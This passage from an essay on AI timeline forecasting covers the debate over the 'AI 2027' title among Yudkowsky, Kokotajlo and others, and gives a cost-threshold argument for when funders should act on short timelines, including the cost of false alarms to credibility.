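Forecasts that are too early also do harm. A commenter told Yudkowsky that some of the most prominent voices in AI safety, including Anthropic and Kokotajlo's group, were naming 2027. If those dates prove much too early, Cotra will deserve some credit for having favored later ones. Yudkowsky partly agreed about the danger. He thought the title *AI 2027* had sacrificed future credibility for short-term attention, but he had not complained because he expected that complaining would change nothing. Kokotajlo replied that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error on his part.

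*The practical value of flawed models* includes an argument that the two kinds of error are unequal. Someone who acts on a short timeline and turns out to be wrong may suffer embarrassment, lost legitimacy or a damaged career. Someone who ignores a short timeline that turns out to be right has failed to prepare for mass unemployment or new weapons. If C is the cost of acting wrongly and L is the cost of wrongly failing to act, acting is better whenever the probability of a short timeline is above

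C ÷ (C + L).

When L is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent, the same probability that Karnofsky considered sufficient in 2016. Cotra's 15 percent and Kokotajlo's much higher figure both exceed this threshold, so a funder that believes either one should act on short timelines.

The calculation treats each warning as a separate event with a fixed downside, C. But people who have heard one false alarm are less likely to listen to the next, so C also includes the value that later warnings lose. This loss is greatest for public predictions that name a year. It is much smaller for a funder that quietly prepares for an early date, which is roughly what Karnofsky says he did from 2016 to 2022.
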